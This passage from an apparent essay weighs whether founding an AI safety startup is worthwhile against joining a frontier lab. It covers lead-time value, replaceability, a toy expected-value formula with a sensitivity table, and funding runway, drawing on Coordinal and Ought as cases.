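
Stripe and Slack show that an obvious need can go unmet for years, but they are weaker evidence about needs that the richest companies in the industry are already trying to meet. Labs want AI agents that are good at writing code and running experiments, because they sell those agents and use them in their own research. They have much less reason to build tools that let outsiders check their claims, so a founder working on independent tests is harder to replace than one working on a better coding agent.

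The value of a six-month lead depends on when people need the product. Suppose a monitor is needed for 20 months and prevents harm at a steady rate. If a company releases it six months before a rival would have, the company can claim 30% of the benefit. If the monitor is needed for five years, that share falls to 10%. If the only real danger comes in the fourth month, the company can claim nearly all the benefit, but it can claim almost none if the danger comes in the tenth, when the rival's monitor would have been available.

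Short timelines therefore make a lead more valuable but harder to keep, because labs build faster as their own models improve. Mehta's tools lost their advantage within about a year.

### Joining a lab instead

A founder also gives up other work. For many people who could start a technical safety company, the main alternative is a job at a frontier lab. Hobbhahn thinks safety work can do the most at labs, which is a reason to take the job. Mawby and Landes reply that most AI runs outside the labs, in businesses and governments, and that one more employee often has less effect on a large organisation than a founder has outside it.

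Other people can do lab jobs too. If a new hire would do ten units of useful safety work in a year and the next-best candidate would do nine, the hire adds only one. BlueDot tells potential founders that they give up relatively little if someone else could easily take over their work, and that the decision is harder if their present job is already important. Replaceability applies to both options, so people who say that a lab would have built a startup's product anyway should also ask whom the lab would have hired instead of the founder.

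The job a founder would otherwise take may not be available. Mehta discussed working with METR after Coordinal and applied for a position there, but he didn't pass the work trial and took contract work instead. But Catalyze listed as a risk of its own programme that it might take up talented people's time when they could have used it better elsewhere. Seldon Labs has the opposite worry, that its best applicants will join labs.

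### An illustrative estimate

A rough formula brings these considerations together:

**Value = p[(1 − d)cB − dH] − b**

Here p is the chance that the company succeeds, and d is the chance that a successful company drifts from its purpose. B is the good its product does if it doesn't drift, and c is the share of that good that wouldn't have happened without the company. H is the harm the company adds if it drifts, and b is the good the founder would have done in the next best job. A failed company counts as zero, apart from the founder's lost time.

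The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose p is 0.1, c is 0.3, B is 100 units of reduced risk and H is 50. If the founder's next best job is worth nothing, so b is 0, founding breaks even when d is 0.375, because the expected good, 0.625 × 30, then equals the expected harm, 0.375 × 50. If that job is worth 0.5 units, the break-even value of d falls to about 0.31.

Suppose d is 0.2 and b is 0.5. The expected good is then 24 and the expected harm is 10. Multiplying the difference by the 10% chance of success gives 1.4, and subtracting 0.5 leaves 0.9, so founding is worthwhile. The table shows how much each number could change, with the others fixed, before founding stops being worthwhile.

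| Input | Starting guess | Founding stops being worthwhile when it is |
|---|---|---|
| p, chance of success | 0.1 | below about 0.04 |
| c, share that wouldn't happen anyway | 0.3 | below about 0.19 |
| d, chance of drift | 0.2 | above about 0.31 |
| B, benefit | 100 | below about 63 |
| H, harm after drift | 50 | above 95 |
| b, value of the next best job | 0.5 | above 1.4 |

Raising p, the chance that the company succeeds, increases the expected good and the expected harm in the same proportion. It therefore can't turn a harmful company into a good one, even though it is what founders worry about most. If d were 0.5, the expected harm of a successful company would exceed the expected good by 10 units, and doubling its chance of success would double the expected harm. An incubator that makes companies more likely to succeed helps only if those companies would do more good than harm after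 succeeding.

The kind of drift matters as much as the chance of it. A company that ends up selling ordinary security middleware may do no harm, so H is close to 0. With the other starting guesses unchanged, founding would then be worthwhile unless the chance of drift (d) exceeded 83%. A company that drifts into selling training environments to labs could have an H far above 95, and then even a 20% chance would be too high. Founders therefore need to think about which business they would fall back on if the first one didn't sell.

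The inputs also affect one another. Elverlin's secrecy was meant to reduce H, but it lowered p. Drift may even save some companies, if investors mostly fund middleware. So d has to describe the companies that succeed, which may drift more often than startups in general. The record of Goodfire, OpenAI and Anthropic is too short and too disputed to give a reliable figure.

The formula counts only the founder's time. If three people leave jobs worth 0.5 units each to start the company, b becomes 1.5 and the result is slightly negative. Donors' money has other uses too. Investors' money matters less if it would otherwise have gone into an ordinary software company.

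### How long to keep trying

Mehta suspects that very small grants can do more harm than good, because they keep a founder going without paying for what the project needs. In the formula, such a grant increases b but barely raises p. He regrets spending so cautiously at first, and thinks he should have run his benchmark experiments six to ten months earlier and ignored the platform.

Ought, the nonprofit behind Elicit, had far more room for mistakes. In a comment on *AI Safety Ecosystem Research notes*, Austin Chen, a friend of Elicit's founders, estimated from tax filings that Ought had spent about $10 million over its lifetime. It changed direction several times and ran a prediction market before Elicit became popular. It later got about $8 million back by selling its shares in Elicit, and it can spend that money on other charitable projects. Ought spent roughly 80 times what Coordinal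 raised, so its success is weak evidence of what a founder can do with $125,000.

Hobbhahn proposes that a funder pay for six months of exploration before the founder chooses a legal form. If the work suited a company, the money would become an investment, and if not, a donation. Mehta thinks a founder needs at least six to twelve months without having to raise money. A founder who learned in the first six months that the labs were building the same thing, and stopped, would lose half a year, whereas Coordinal and AISafety.com each took about 18 months.
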